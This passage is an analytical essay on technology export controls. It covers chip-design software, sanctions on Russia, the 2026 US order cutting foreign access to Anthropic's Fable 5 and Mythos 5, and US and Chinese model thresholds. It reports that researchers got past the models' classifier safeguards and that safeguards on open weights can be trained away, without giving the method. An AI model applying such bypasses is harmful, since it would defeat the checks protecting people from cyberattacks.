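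Huawei's work is not good evidence about the letters either. The company has been on the Entity List since 2019, and Phlexing had spent several years developing tools with it. The earlier restrictions and the prospect of more gave Huawei a reason to support Chinese developers long before May 2025.

New methods of building chips may give Chinese developers of chip-design software a better chance to compete. Huawei wants to match advanced chips by stacking circuits in three dimensions, which would reduce its need for the Western manufacturing equipment it cannot buy. The software developers are adapting their tools to this approach, but analysts quoted in *Can Huawei's breakthrough help China's chip design software firms catch US rivals?* (Cao, 2026) expected that they would find it very hard to break the American suppliers' hold on the market.

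Researchers who study technology controls in general disagree about how far the controls backfire. Wessner (2026), in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, argues that the controls can delay China but cannot secure a lasting American lead. Hale (2026), in *US export controls actually helped China iron out tech supply chain 'chokepoints'*, describes a report that goes further, concluding that Chinese companies have benefited.

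So far, the evidence on design software fits Wessner's view better. The restrictions have given Chinese customers a strong reason to want local tools, but demand alone does not make those tools good enough. Threatening a ban and then withdrawing it may be the worst option for American security, because customers learn that they need a substitute and can keep using the best American software until they have one.

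### The bans on design software for Russia

The restrictions on Russia that officials had in mind in October 2025 cover much more ordinary programs. On 18 December 2023 the European Union banned the supply of certain business and industrial software to the Russian government and to any organisation established in Russia. The industrial software on the list includes computer-aided design (CAD), which engineers use to draw parts and products, and computer-aided manufacturing (CAM), which turns those drawings into instructions for machine tools. It also includes programs for modelling buildings and for designing products to order.

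The business part covers software for running a company, such as systems for accounting, stock control and customer records. The EU allowed exceptions, including licences for the Russian subsidiaries of Western companies.

The United States adopted similar restrictions on 12 June 2024, effective that September. BIS required an export licence for the same broad types of software, even those classified as EAR99, which usually need none. It exempted customers working only in agriculture or medicine. The Treasury separately banned support and cloud services for these programs. That closed a gap, because a Russian engineer who uses a program on an American company's server may never receive a copy of it.

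The United States had already restricted chip-design software for Russia in February 2022, along with all sales to the Russian military. The new rules therefore mattered most for customers that were civilian or claimed to be. The reasoning resembles the security case for the China letters. A factory can use the same software to make parts for tractors or armoured vehicles, and a supplier abroad cannot see which it is making.

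The EU's stated aim was to weaken Russian industry as a whole, not just to keep design tools from weapons makers, which explains why its list includes customer databases. The United States put more emphasis on Russia's ability to produce for the war.

These are sanctions against a country for invading its neighbour, and the governments that imposed them presented them that way, so the choice of target is openly political. The reasons are also partly technical, because modern arms factories depend on CAD and CAM, although the link to arms production is much weaker for software that manages holiday requests.

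Industrial design software was easier to get from suppliers outside the restricting countries than chip-design software was. The Russian company ASCON sells its own CAD program, KOMPAS-3D, and Chinese companies sell others. But switching programs is expensive, because a manufacturer may have years of drawings in the old program's format and machines set up to work with it.

Evasion is hard to measure because copying a program creates no customs record. Russian companies can keep using installed copies, remove the copy protection or buy through a firm in a third country. In March 2022 a Russian government plan proposed ending penalties for using unlicensed software from countries that had imposed sanctions. The Cadence case shows that a determined customer may need only a false name, a helpful salesman and a password for the supplier's download page. But pirated copies come without updates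 or technical help, so a ban can make a program less useful in Russia over time even if copies still get in.

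## The 2026 US order barring foreigners from two AI models

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department sent the AI company Anthropic an is-informed letter, the kind of private notice it had sent to suppliers of chip-design software a year earlier. The letter required Anthropic to get an export licence before any foreigner, anywhere in the world, could use its two newest models. The earlier letters clearly stopped copies of software from leaving the country, because chip designers receive copies of the programs they use. It was less clear what Anthropic would be exporting, because its customers type a request and get an answer from a computer in a data centre, without receiving a copy of the model.

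### From release to withdrawal

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), both use the same underlying model, which can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. The company offered Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, only to a small group of partners for defending computer systems. It offered Fable 5 to the public, with safeguards meant to prevent users from accessing those skills. These include classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor each conversation and block requests that look dangerous.

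Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, soon found a way past some of these safeguards, and officials in Washington heard about it. At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. He told the company to apply for a licence before exporting either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". He threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of Bloomberg's story.

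The order also applied to foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. A French engineer on a work visa could no longer use a model she had helped to build. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone that evening.

Business customers would have faced the same difficulty. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig warned that many companies had built the models into their own tools, and that an employer might itself be making a deemed export if a foreign employee used one.

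In a letter on 26 June, Lutnick exempted certain "trusted partners" from the requirement for Mythos 5. The exemption covered more than 100 American companies and government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). It also covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's. Lutnick did not mention Fable 5, the weaker model. Four days later he withdrew the controls on both models.

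| Date | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | The public | A small group of security partners |
| 12 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 June | No customers | More than 100 listed US institutions |
| 30 June | The public, from the following day | A set of US organisations, with more partners to follow |

After the government withdrew the licence requirement, Anthropic was still coordinating with officials over which other partners, American and foreign, should get Mythos 5. Officials therefore kept some influence over who could use the model.

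### What Anthropic undertook in return

According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), Lutnick tied the withdrawal of the restrictions to three commitments by Anthropic: to look for and address security risks, to report malicious activity to the government, and to cooperate on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. He said he could reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke these commitments.

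Anthropic's own list is more detailed. For models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, it promised to let officials test both the model and its safeguards before a broad release. It also promised to tell the government quickly about serious ways around the safeguards, provide staff and computing power for joint research, and help develop a voluntary industry standard. By then it had trained a new classifier, which it said blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. The classifier also blocked harmless programming requests more often than before.

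The bargain differed from the exchange of design software for rare earths because these promises concerned the risk officials had raised. It was closer to the 1996 arrangement that let companies export 56-bit encryption if they helped to build a key-recovery system. But a promise about future models does not make Fable 5 safer. The government had used its power over one product to get an early look at the next ones, though an executive order of 2 June had left such access voluntary.

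At a House hearing in July, a congressman doubted that the government could make the next company come forward. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, answered that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" (S&P Global, 2026). Lutnick described the result more vaguely, writing in a post that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests (Fortune, 2026).

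### The two legal authorities

Lutnick cited two provisions, and the worldwide ban fits neither well. One, section 4817(b)(1) of Title 50 of the U.S. Code, lets Commerce impose interim controls on emerging technology by informing a single company. Under its text, however, those controls apply to technology that officials have already identified as essential to national security. Several departments must take part in that identification, which must include a public comment period.

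Anthropic had released the models three days before the letter, which left no time for public comment. Kessler told the July hearing that the decision had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one. In a letter of 18 June, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026), four House members, two from each party, had already asked Lutnick on what basis he could skip these steps. Commerce would have to argue that an earlier process had already covered AI of this kind, or that its other authority was enough.

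Commerce also may not use section 4817 to control anything that the main statute on economic sanctions protects as "informational materials". Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* treats this protection as a limit on sanctions with no equivalent in the export regulations, but section 4817 refers to it directly. If a model or its answers count as informational materials, Commerce could not rely on section 4817 to control them.

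The second authority was the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 744.22 Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country)*, a regulation on military intelligence. It lets the Bureau require a licence for "specific exports" when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach certain military intelligence users. It covers Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia and Venezuela, along with a few embargoed countries such as Iran and North Korea. It defines the forbidden use narrowly, as work on weapons and other military items that supports a military intelligence organisation. A Toronto hospital's use of Fable 5 to tidy up its appointment software falls far outside that definition.

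Commerce's most obvious defence of the order is that it prevents diversion. A Chinese intelligence officer could open an account from Toronto under a false name, much as a Chinese military university had bought Cadence's software through a front. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Lutnick's letter of 26 June referred to "diversion risks". The danger was real, since Anthropic could not verify nationality. But the same officer could just as easily have pretended to be American, and the order also excluded foreign users whose identity nobody doubted. One was Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that was testing the models when it lost access. Under the regulation, BIS would have reviewed any application to restore that access with a presumption of denial.

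The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) finds a factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence, given what the models can reportedly do. But it calls a licence requirement for every foreigner, regardless of country or use, "without precedent". The 2025 letters on design software had stretched the same kind of power by treating all of China as a risk, and the 2026 order went further by treating every foreign country as a risk, including close military allies.

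### Does answering a prompt release a model?

Even if the models were dangerous enough to control, the Commerce Department could restrict only exports. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export* defines an export as sending an item out of the country, or "releasing" technology or source code to a foreigner in the United States. The model weights are the clearest example of technology in this case, and they stay on the provider's servers. A user in Toronto sees the model's text output, but not its weights or source code.

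Reddie (2026) writes in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that what crosses the border is "access to capability rather than possession of technology". BIS had advised companies in three opinions, issued in 2009, 2011 and 2014, that such access was not an export.

In the earliest opinion, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2009) concluded that renting out computing power over the internet fell outside the export regulations, because the provider sent the customer no goods, software or technology. The provider therefore did not have to ask about customers' nationality. However, sending a customer a controlled program or an unpublished manual would still be an export, and a provider still needed a licence if it knew that its service would directly assist certain weapons programmes.

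The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) extended this reasoning to finished programs that customers use online without downloading, including restricted encryption software. Brazil's parliament, for example, needs an export licence to receive American encryption software for a large network, but under this opinion it could use the same software without a licence if the program stayed on a server in the United States.

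Export Law Blog's *Some Clouds Do Have Silver Linings (or Not)* pointed out at the time that a customer gets the same use from a hosted program as from an installed one. BIS was asking whether the customer possessed a copy. But the encryption rules were supposed to limit foreign governments' ability to keep secrets, and that ability does not depend on where the program is installed.

Harvard Law Review makes two more points against Commerce. First, BIS explained in a 2016 rule that "theoretical or potential access" to technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. Second, the deemed-export rule leaves out object code, even though an engineer can sometimes reconstruct something like the source code from it, slowly and with difficulty. If sharing object code is not a release despite that possibility, it is hard to see why letting someone question a model would be.

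The comparison supports the argument only for foreigners inside the United States. Sending object code to Toronto is an ordinary export, so for users abroad the argument must depend on the fact that Anthropic sends them no part of the model.

Harvard Law Review also suggests that Anthropic could have relied on the exclusion for published software, since hundreds of millions of people had access to its models. This is less convincing, because nobody outside the company could obtain a copy of Fable 5 and pass it on. If letting a foreigner use a model does not count as releasing it to them, it does not count as publishing the model either, however many people have access.

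### The government's best reply

Commerce could answer that a user can take a great deal from a model without seeing its weights. In distillation, a developer asks a strong model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers, which gives the second model some of the first one's abilities. Anthropic itself has complained that Chinese developers such as DeepSeek do this. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) describes an unconfirmed report linking the order to this fear. According to the report, a group connected to China had gained access to Mythos, and officials worried about copying. Anthropic replied that the government had never raised the matter.

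Developers use distillation in practice, which weakens the comparison with object code. But distillation takes a huge number of questions, and one answer to a Canadian programmer transfers almost nothing. The risk would justify limits on heavy or suspicious use, which a provider can apply to Americans as well, but the risk is a poor reason to treat every exchange with a foreigner as an export of the whole model.

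A better reply is that some of a model's answers may themselves be controlled. The export regulations define "technology" to include information needed to develop or use other controlled items, which include some tools for cyberattacks. Rozenshtein (2026) argues in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that this definition arguably covers some of what a model writes. On this theory, it doesn't matter whether the model has been released, because the user plainly receives the answer. The theory is also compatible with the 2014 opinion, in which BIS said that cloud use involved no export of software but that "there may be export of technology".

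The older opinions also dealt with a different sort of service, in which customers supplied their own data and got back processed results. Fable 5 can supply knowledge that the customer never had, such as the location of a flaw in someone else's program.

However, Lutnick's order restricted the two models as a whole, without mentioning any type of answer or any controlled item that an answer might help to build. Many useful answers about security would also need no licence, because the cyber rules exempt information sent to the people who will fix a flaw. The theory supports controlling particular answers, and could support a ban on all foreign use only if Anthropic's safeguards were too weak to block those answers.

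Congress appears to have doubted the government's power too. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate remote use of controlled technology. The bill had not become law when Lutnick sent his letter. The bill does not prove that BIS lacked the power, since legislators sometimes spell out a power that an agency already has. But BIS's own rule of November 2026 on remote access to advanced chips requires a licence for the chips themselves, which are physical goods.

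Commerce's legal case was strongest for barring Anthropic's foreign employees, at least those who worked directly with the model weights. These employees were among the first people Lutnick exempted when he eased the controls on Mythos 5. The case for barring ordinary foreign users was weak, although a judge might have accepted a narrower order aimed at dangerous answers.

### How serious was the bypass?

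David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, wrote that a trusted partner had shown how to get around Fable 5's safeguards, enabling the "operability of a cyber weapon". He said the government asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and used export controls only after the company refused. An unnamed official quoted in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* similarly said that the administration had first tried to get Anthropic to pause. The official added that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, perhaps within a few weeks.

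Anthropic gave a much milder account. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the night of the shutdown, described a narrow technique that had revealed a few minor, already known flaws. The company later added that in one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw.

Anthropic then ran the same tasks on other models, and several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Every model it tested could produce the demonstration, even its own older, smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. If these results are right, the order denied foreigners capabilities they could get elsewhere, including from a Chinese supplier.

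Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but its account has some support. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, quotes a cybersecurity researcher who reviewed the findings and saw people "asking questions normal defenders would ask AI". Anthropic also reports that the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. That agreement matters because Kessler named CAISI when a congresswoman asked who in the government assesses such risks. He said that the order rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model", and declined to say whether Amazon's chief executive had raised the alarm.

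How much the comparison with other models matters depends on what officials were trying to prevent. Hoefer distinguishes between controlling a model only when it adds to what an adversary could already do and controlling any model that has a dangerous ability, whatever else is on the market. Anthropic's tests are a good argument against the order under the first approach. They are irrelevant under the second, but then officials, who did not require a licence for GPT-5.5, should have required one for that model too.

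Officials had a better argument than either of these. Fable 5 had all of Mythos 5's abilities, which Anthropic said no other model could match, and only the safeguards kept the public from using them. A small hole in those safeguards might lead to a larger one. Anthropic had itself written that someone would probably eventually find a universal bypass, which would allow a wide range of dangerous uses. An official who had just learned of the first hole could reasonably want the model offline while experts checked how far it went.

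That argument supports a short pause, but it does not explain why the order targeted foreigners, since the technique worked equally well for an American criminal. Transformer suspects that the government wanted to stop everyone from using Fable 5 and chose export law because it was available, knowing that Anthropic could not separate its users by nationality. This is probably the best explanation, because export law let officials act within hours, but only against foreigners.

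### Caution or retaliation

Many observers saw a different motive. The administration was already in a bitter dispute with Anthropic over military use of its models, and in February President Trump had told federal agencies to stop using them. According to Rozenshtein, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order as further proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel the company. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other companies' models with similar abilities.

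Even well-informed critics were unsure how to interpret the order. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Dean Ball, a former adviser to the administration, could not tell whether it was "lawfare against Anthropic in particular or extreme national-security hawkery". Ball also found it absurd that an administration willing to sell advanced AI chips to China would keep the British from using an American model. Chris McGuire, who worked on AI and chip policy at the State Department and the White House, made a similar complaint about Canadians in *Emergency Pod* (Schneider, 2026). He saw deep personal animosity on both sides, but also real security risks.

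Others thought Anthropic had brought the order on itself by saying publicly that Mythos was too dangerous to release broadly, then making the same model, with safeguards, available to millions of people. The security researcher Peter Girnus wrote that after such warnings, "eventually a government takes you at your word".

The public record supports security as the motive better than retaliation. Amazon's report existed, and officials lifted the controls within 18 days, after Anthropic blocked the technique. They also asked OpenAI, which was not part of the feud, to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. No published document or testimony shows that anyone ordered the ban as punishment.

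But OpenAI received a request before its launch, while Anthropic received a legal order after its launch, with a threat of prosecution. The feud may help explain that difference even if it was not the reason for the ban. A senior official told Lawrence (2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*) that the company's handling of the problem had damaged the government's trust. Officials who already distrusted Anthropic could easily have seen a technical disagreement as recklessness.

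The order was political in form, whatever its motive. Lutnick issued it by private letter, gave no evidence and sorted users by nationality. When he began to relax the ban, he started with American institutions and left allied governments waiting. Some European lawmakers concluded that Washington had a "kill switch" for technology they depended on. Christakis, in *The Anthropic episode*, rejects the idea that the order was aimed at Europe, and nothing in the record suggests that it was. Still, a European hospital or bank that lost a service overnight has reason to look for another supplier, whether or not anyone meant to harm it. William Reinsch, who once ran US dual-use export controls, gives the same warning in CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, recalling that strict American controls on encryption, satellites and night-vision equipment encouraged foreign buyers to turn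 to other products and foreign countries to develop them.

### The Legion LegalTech lawsuit

An Anthropic customer challenged the order in court. Legion LegalTech, based in San Jose, makes software, built on Anthropic's models, that helps lawyers draft documents and manage cases. Some of its developers are Canadians who work from Canada. On 23 June it sued the government in federal court in Washington, claiming "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Anthropic did not join the suit and, when asked about it, pointed to an earlier statement thanking the administration for its partnership in resolving the matter.

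Because courts can review so little of an export decision, Legion argued that the government had exceeded its legal powers. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports that Legion also cited its contractual right to use Fable 5. In its complaint, Legion also invoked the protection for informational materials, which would have required a judge to decide how the law classifies a model's answers.

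Legion asked the court to strike down the order and planned to seek an injunction suspending it in the meantime. Commerce withdrew the controls a week after Legion sued. Lutnick had kept the right to reimpose them, so Legion could have argued that the dispute was still alive, but it dropped the case once it had access again. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* quotes one of Legion's lawyers as saying the case had been about whether an agency could shut off such a service "without warning, without evidence, and without process". As with Bernstein's challenge to the encryption rules, the government backed down before a court could settle the main point, and no judge ruled on whether answering a foreigner's prompt is an export.

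## General rules for advanced AI models in the United States and China

The June 2026 order named Fable 5 and Mythos 5, so American officials did not have to say which other models were dangerous enough to control. A general rule needs a definition that any company can check before exporting. The United States published such a rule in January 2025 and abandoned it within four months. China proposed its own in October 2026, using the same figure for training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model.

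### The American threshold of 2025

The Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule in its last week. Most of the rule concerned advanced chips, but it also put model weights on the Commerce Control List for the first time. It covered the weights of closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, if training had taken more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations (single additions or multiplications). 30,000 chips, each doing 400 trillion operations a second, would take about 96 days to reach that number.

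President Biden had already used this figure in an executive order of October 2023, which required developers to tell the government about models above it. Hardly any released model had passed it by January 2025, so the rule was aimed mainly at the next generation of models. Officials feared that these models would help people build weapons of mass destruction or attack computer systems, although nobody had yet been able to test most of them.

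The rule left out open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. BIS reasoned that the best of them were less capable than the best closed models, and that the benefits of letting developers publish weights outweighed the risks for the time being. The EAR already exclude most published technology. BIS also took foreign availability into account more directly than most export controls do, by exempting closed models that were less powerful than the best open one. A foreigner refused such a model could download a better one.

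Caixin Global's *Detailed Explanation of New U.S. Export Controls on AI Chips* (2025) describes exceptions for close allies, conditions for a middle group of countries, and stricter limits for China and embargoed states. The choice of countries was more political than the compute threshold, because engineers could defend the threshold but could not determine which countries belonged in the middle group.

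Companies had 120 days to prepare for the rule. In May 2025, just before that period ended, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) argued that the rule would burden American companies and offend dozens of countries by giving them second-class status. BIS says it never enforced the rule and formally removed it in November 2026 as part of its new rule on remote access to chips. The new administration gave more weight to sales and diplomacy than the previous one had, and models had not become safer between January and May 2025.

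### The voluntary system that followed

The United States now has no published definition of a model too advanced to export freely. It relies on an executive order of 2 June 2026 and an unpublished framework that the administration drew up in August for closed frontier models, the most capable ones. Under these arrangements, developers give the government access to a new model for up to 30 days before release.

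The government describes the system as voluntary, but critics call it licensing in practice. For example, officials asked OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 only to vetted partners at first, and the company did so. No law required OpenAI to comply, but any company that receives such a request knows what happened to Anthropic.

The government can reasonably reply that a request for 30 days' access is much weaker than a licence requirement. Officials can block a sale indefinitely by refusing an export licence, whereas a developer that shares its model for testing still decides whether to release it. But BIS can send an is-informed letter when the 30 days are up, which weakens this reply because a developer has to consider what officials want even when they have ordered nothing. The clearest evidence that the system is voluntary would be a company that refused access, released its model and suffered no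 consequences.

The arrangement is harder to judge than the abandoned rule because its framework is unpublished. Anyone could read the rule's 10<sup>26</sup> threshold and argue that it was too low or too high. Outsiders cannot check whether the government treats two equally capable models alike under the unpublished framework, and a small developer may not know whether the framework applies to it.

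BIS still publishes detailed rules for chips, so American export law is now much more precise about the machines that train a model than about the model itself. In November 2026 BIS added a licence requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it saw a high risk of diversion. American companies that file certain reports are exempt. BIS also exempted "commercial recommender systems", such as those that online shops use, from the new limits on computing power for Chinese companies.

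### What China has proposed and what already applies

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries issued Announcement No. 48, which would add 40 technologies to the country's catalogue of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with a licence. Twenty-three concern AI, and the rest concern biomedicine and solar power. The ministries invited comments until 15 November and set no date for the final catalogue (商务部, 2026).

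The registration requirement took effect the day the announcement appeared and lasts until the revised catalogue takes effect. A company must now register before it exports any of the listed technologies, even if it had already started the export. This applies when it transfers ownership of the technology abroad, licenses it for use abroad, or comes under the control of a foreign owner. The company must report the recipient, destination country, purpose and price. The ministry can also require registration in other cases by sending a notice, a power similar to BIS's power to write to a single company.

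Registering may differ little from applying for permission. *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026) quotes Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster, as writing that the two Chinese developers had registered and "obtained open-source and overseas licensing rights". A company does not normally obtain a right by registering unless someone could have withheld it. Although China calls its interim system registration and the United States calls its own system voluntary, a prudent developer in either country will probably wait for officials before going ahead.

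A ministry spokesperson gave the official reasons in *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), an interview published by the state broadcaster's news service, 央视新闻. The draft bans exports of technology that uses AI to generate and mutate malicious code, because attackers could use it against power grids or defence systems. It restricts exports of technology that uses AI to help find software flaws, the same capability that worried American officials in Fable 5. These entries name a specific harm and a capability that leads to it, which is more than Lutnick's letter to Anthropic did.

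The rest of the draft is based more on economic strategy. The spokesperson promised to remove technologies from the list once they were no longer advanced, even though an outdated hacking tool can still do damage. The spokesperson justified including methods for manufacturing solar cells by citing solar power's growing use in spacecraft, drones and defence, but China also dominates the world's solar industry and wants to maintain that position.

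The background to the draft supports the same conclusion. Manus, a start-up that had developed a popular AI agent in China, moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore in 2025. That December, the American company Meta announced that it would buy Manus for at least $2 billion, but Chinese regulators blocked the purchase in April 2026. *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (荣, 2026), an article in the magazine *Nanfengchuang*, says the case pushed the government towards general rules. That would explain why a change of owner triggers registration. Meta's purchase would have put a valuable Chinese technology under American ownership without making the agent any more dangerous to the public.

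The spokesperson said that the revision was not aimed at any particular country, but the ministry promised to make exports easier between members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, a body China has promoted. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) presents the draft as part of the contest with Washington. If the ministry keeps its promise, it will treat buyers differently depending on their countries' alliances, as the Biden administration did.

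### Three tests for a large model

荣 sets out the draft's conditions for the core technology of a large model, which would include its weights. Meeting any one of them is enough to restrict exports:

- Training took at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations.
- The model has at least 2 trillion parameters, the learned numbers that make up its weights.
- Its abilities rank among the top ten in the world.

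The draft would also restrict any model trained on what the government classes as "important data", whatever the model's size, and would ban exports of models trained on "core data", a more sensitive class.

The ranking test is the oddest of the three, because a model could leave the top ten without changing if competitors released better ones. Rankings also differ between benchmarks, so a company near the cut-off might not know whether it needed a licence. One defence of the test is that it roughly measures foreign availability, since a foreigner who cannot have the world's thirtieth-best model has 29 better ones to choose from. But rank does not measure danger, and the test would still cover ten models even if all of them were harmless.

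DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026) notes that the draft also covers chip design and computing clusters. The ministries proposed performance tests for agents, which carry out tasks by themselves. An agent would fall under the controls, for instance, if it could break a job into a chain of at least 20 steps with 80% accuracy and complete 90% of the steps. Such tests measure what a program can do more directly than counting operations does, but an agent that plans a 20-step cyberattack would get the same score as one that plans a 20-step office move.

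### ERNIE 5.0 under both definitions

The definitions can differ widely. For example, the Chinese company Baidu says its closed model ERNIE 5.0 has about 2.4 trillion parameters. That is over the Chinese limit, so exporting the weights would require a licence regardless of the model's training compute or rank.

The American rule of 2025 would have controlled models according to their training compute. As a rule of thumb, engineers estimate this at about six operations per active parameter for each token, which is a word or part of a word in the training data.

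Training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens

Only active parameters count, because many large models use a small share of their parameters for each token. Baidu has said that ERNIE 5.0 uses less than 3% of its parameters at a time, or at most 72 billion. Each token would take up to 432 billion operations, so Baidu would have needed about 230 trillion tokens to reach 10<sup>26</sup> operations. That is more than six times the 36 trillion that its competitor Alibaba reported for Qwen3 in 2025. If an American company had built ERNIE 5.0, it could therefore probably have exported the weights freely under the AI Diffusion Rule.

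What Baidu does with the model matters as much as the model's size. The table compares how the Chinese draft treats ERNIE 5.0 with how the American rule treats a closed American model above the threshold.

| What the developer does | China's draft | The US rule of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Answers prompts from a company in Jakarta | Not a technology export | No weights exported |
| Runs the model on its own cloud servers abroad | Automatic licence possible | Exception possible for American and allied companies |
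| Installs the full model on the Jakarta company's servers | Export licence | Export licence |
| Publishes the weights | Automatic licence | Not covered |

As the first row shows, China's rule depends on whether restricted technology moves from China to another country, according to the spokesperson. A foreigner who uses a restricted model through an app, a website or a programming interface receives only the answers, so the developer needs no licence. No American court ruled on this question in the dispute over Fable 5.

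That exemption allows Chinese companies to earn money abroad while the technology stays in China, which fits 荣's description of the policy as putting "technological sovereignty" first. It would make less sense if the government mainly feared what foreigners might do with the models, since a criminal can use the internet to ask a model for help with an attack. The exemption can still be defended on safety grounds, because a provider can watch for dangerous requests and close an account, but loses that control once a customer has a copy.

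### Compute and key length

Both governments chose a numerical limit, similar to the old limits on encryption key length. The measure is objective, and a company can calculate its model's figure before exporting anything. As with key length, the cut-off is arbitrary, because a model does not suddenly become dangerous at 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

Key length was nevertheless a better measure of what officials cared about than training compute is. A government could calculate from a key's length whether it could read the messages, but nobody has a formula for calculating the risk of a cyberattack from training compute. More compute generally makes a model better at many things, most of them harmless. A compute threshold would also have treated Fable 5 and Mythos 5 alike, because they differed only in their safeguards.

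Compute is also harder to verify. The State Department could check an encryption program with a simple test, but a model's weights contain no record of the calculations that produced them. An official can count the parameters in a file, but has to rely on the developer or a data centre's records to learn how long the training lasted and how much data it used. This may be one reason for China to have a parameter test as well, even though a model with many parameters, such as ERNIE 5.0, can be trained with fairly modest compute.

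Technical progress undermines the 40-bit key limit and the compute threshold in opposite ways. Faster computers made 40-bit keys too weak for the people who had to use them. Better training methods let developers build equally capable models with less compute, so dangerous models can fall below a fixed threshold. If the compute needed for a given ability halves every year, a model that takes 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train in 2025 will take about an eighth of that in 2028. Developers can also use distillation to pass many of a large model's skills to a much smaller one. A regulator can lower the threshold to keep up, but the threshold will then cover more and more harmless models.

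The amount of compute used to train a model is a better reason to examine the model than to ban its export. Training compute is easy to estimate, developers know it before they know what the finished model can do, and a threshold based on it exempts small companies. Biden's 2023 order used such a threshold to decide who had to report. The AI Diffusion Rule used the same threshold to decide who needed an export licence, which is a heavier consequence to base on such a rough measure.

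### Why nobody can recall published weights

Both definitions leave the same large gap for models with public weights. 财新网's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) reports that models whose weights are already public would stay outside the Chinese controls, and that developers who publish weights in future could get an automatic licence. 东方财富网's *模型参数越来越大 国产算力如何适配？* (2026) puts Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, at 2.8 trillion parameters, well over the limit. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has only 1.6 trillion, but 荣 places it in the world's top ten. Neither model would face any real restriction, because anyone can already download them.

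The exemption partly reflects the fact that a control would fail. Stored at one byte per parameter, Kimi K3 would take up 2.8 terabytes, which fits on one ordinary hard disk. A user with a one-gigabit connection could download it in a little over six hours. If Moonshot then deleted its own copy and the Chinese government ordered every website in China to do the same, copies already in Texas or Berlin would remain. The American government would have the same problem if an American company had published the file.

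When a model is closed, officials can contact the company that controls access to it. Anthropic switched off Fable 5 for all its customers in one evening, and later improved the safeguards for all of them. The developer of an open model can publish a safer version but can't make anyone install it. People who have the weights can also train them further to remove the safeguards, which takes far less computing power than building the model did.

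Testing before release is therefore most useful for open models, because it is the last chance to find a danger while the developer can still keep the weights private. Yet the American framework covers only closed models. Its defenders can argue that these have usually been the most capable, but that holds only as long as open models remain less capable. Even BIS, when it exempted open models in 2025, wrote that the benefits outweighed the risks "currently". Defenders can also argue that American restrictions would not stop Chinese companies from publishing their own models, and an American developer might persuade a court that requiring permission to publish weights is a prior restraint.

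China's draft keeps a little more control when a model is published. A developer would still have to apply for an automatic licence, though the spokesperson said that most such exports could go ahead as soon as the company declared them. Officials would at least learn about a release beforehand. If they came to see open models as a threat, they could stop making the licences automatic without designing a new system.

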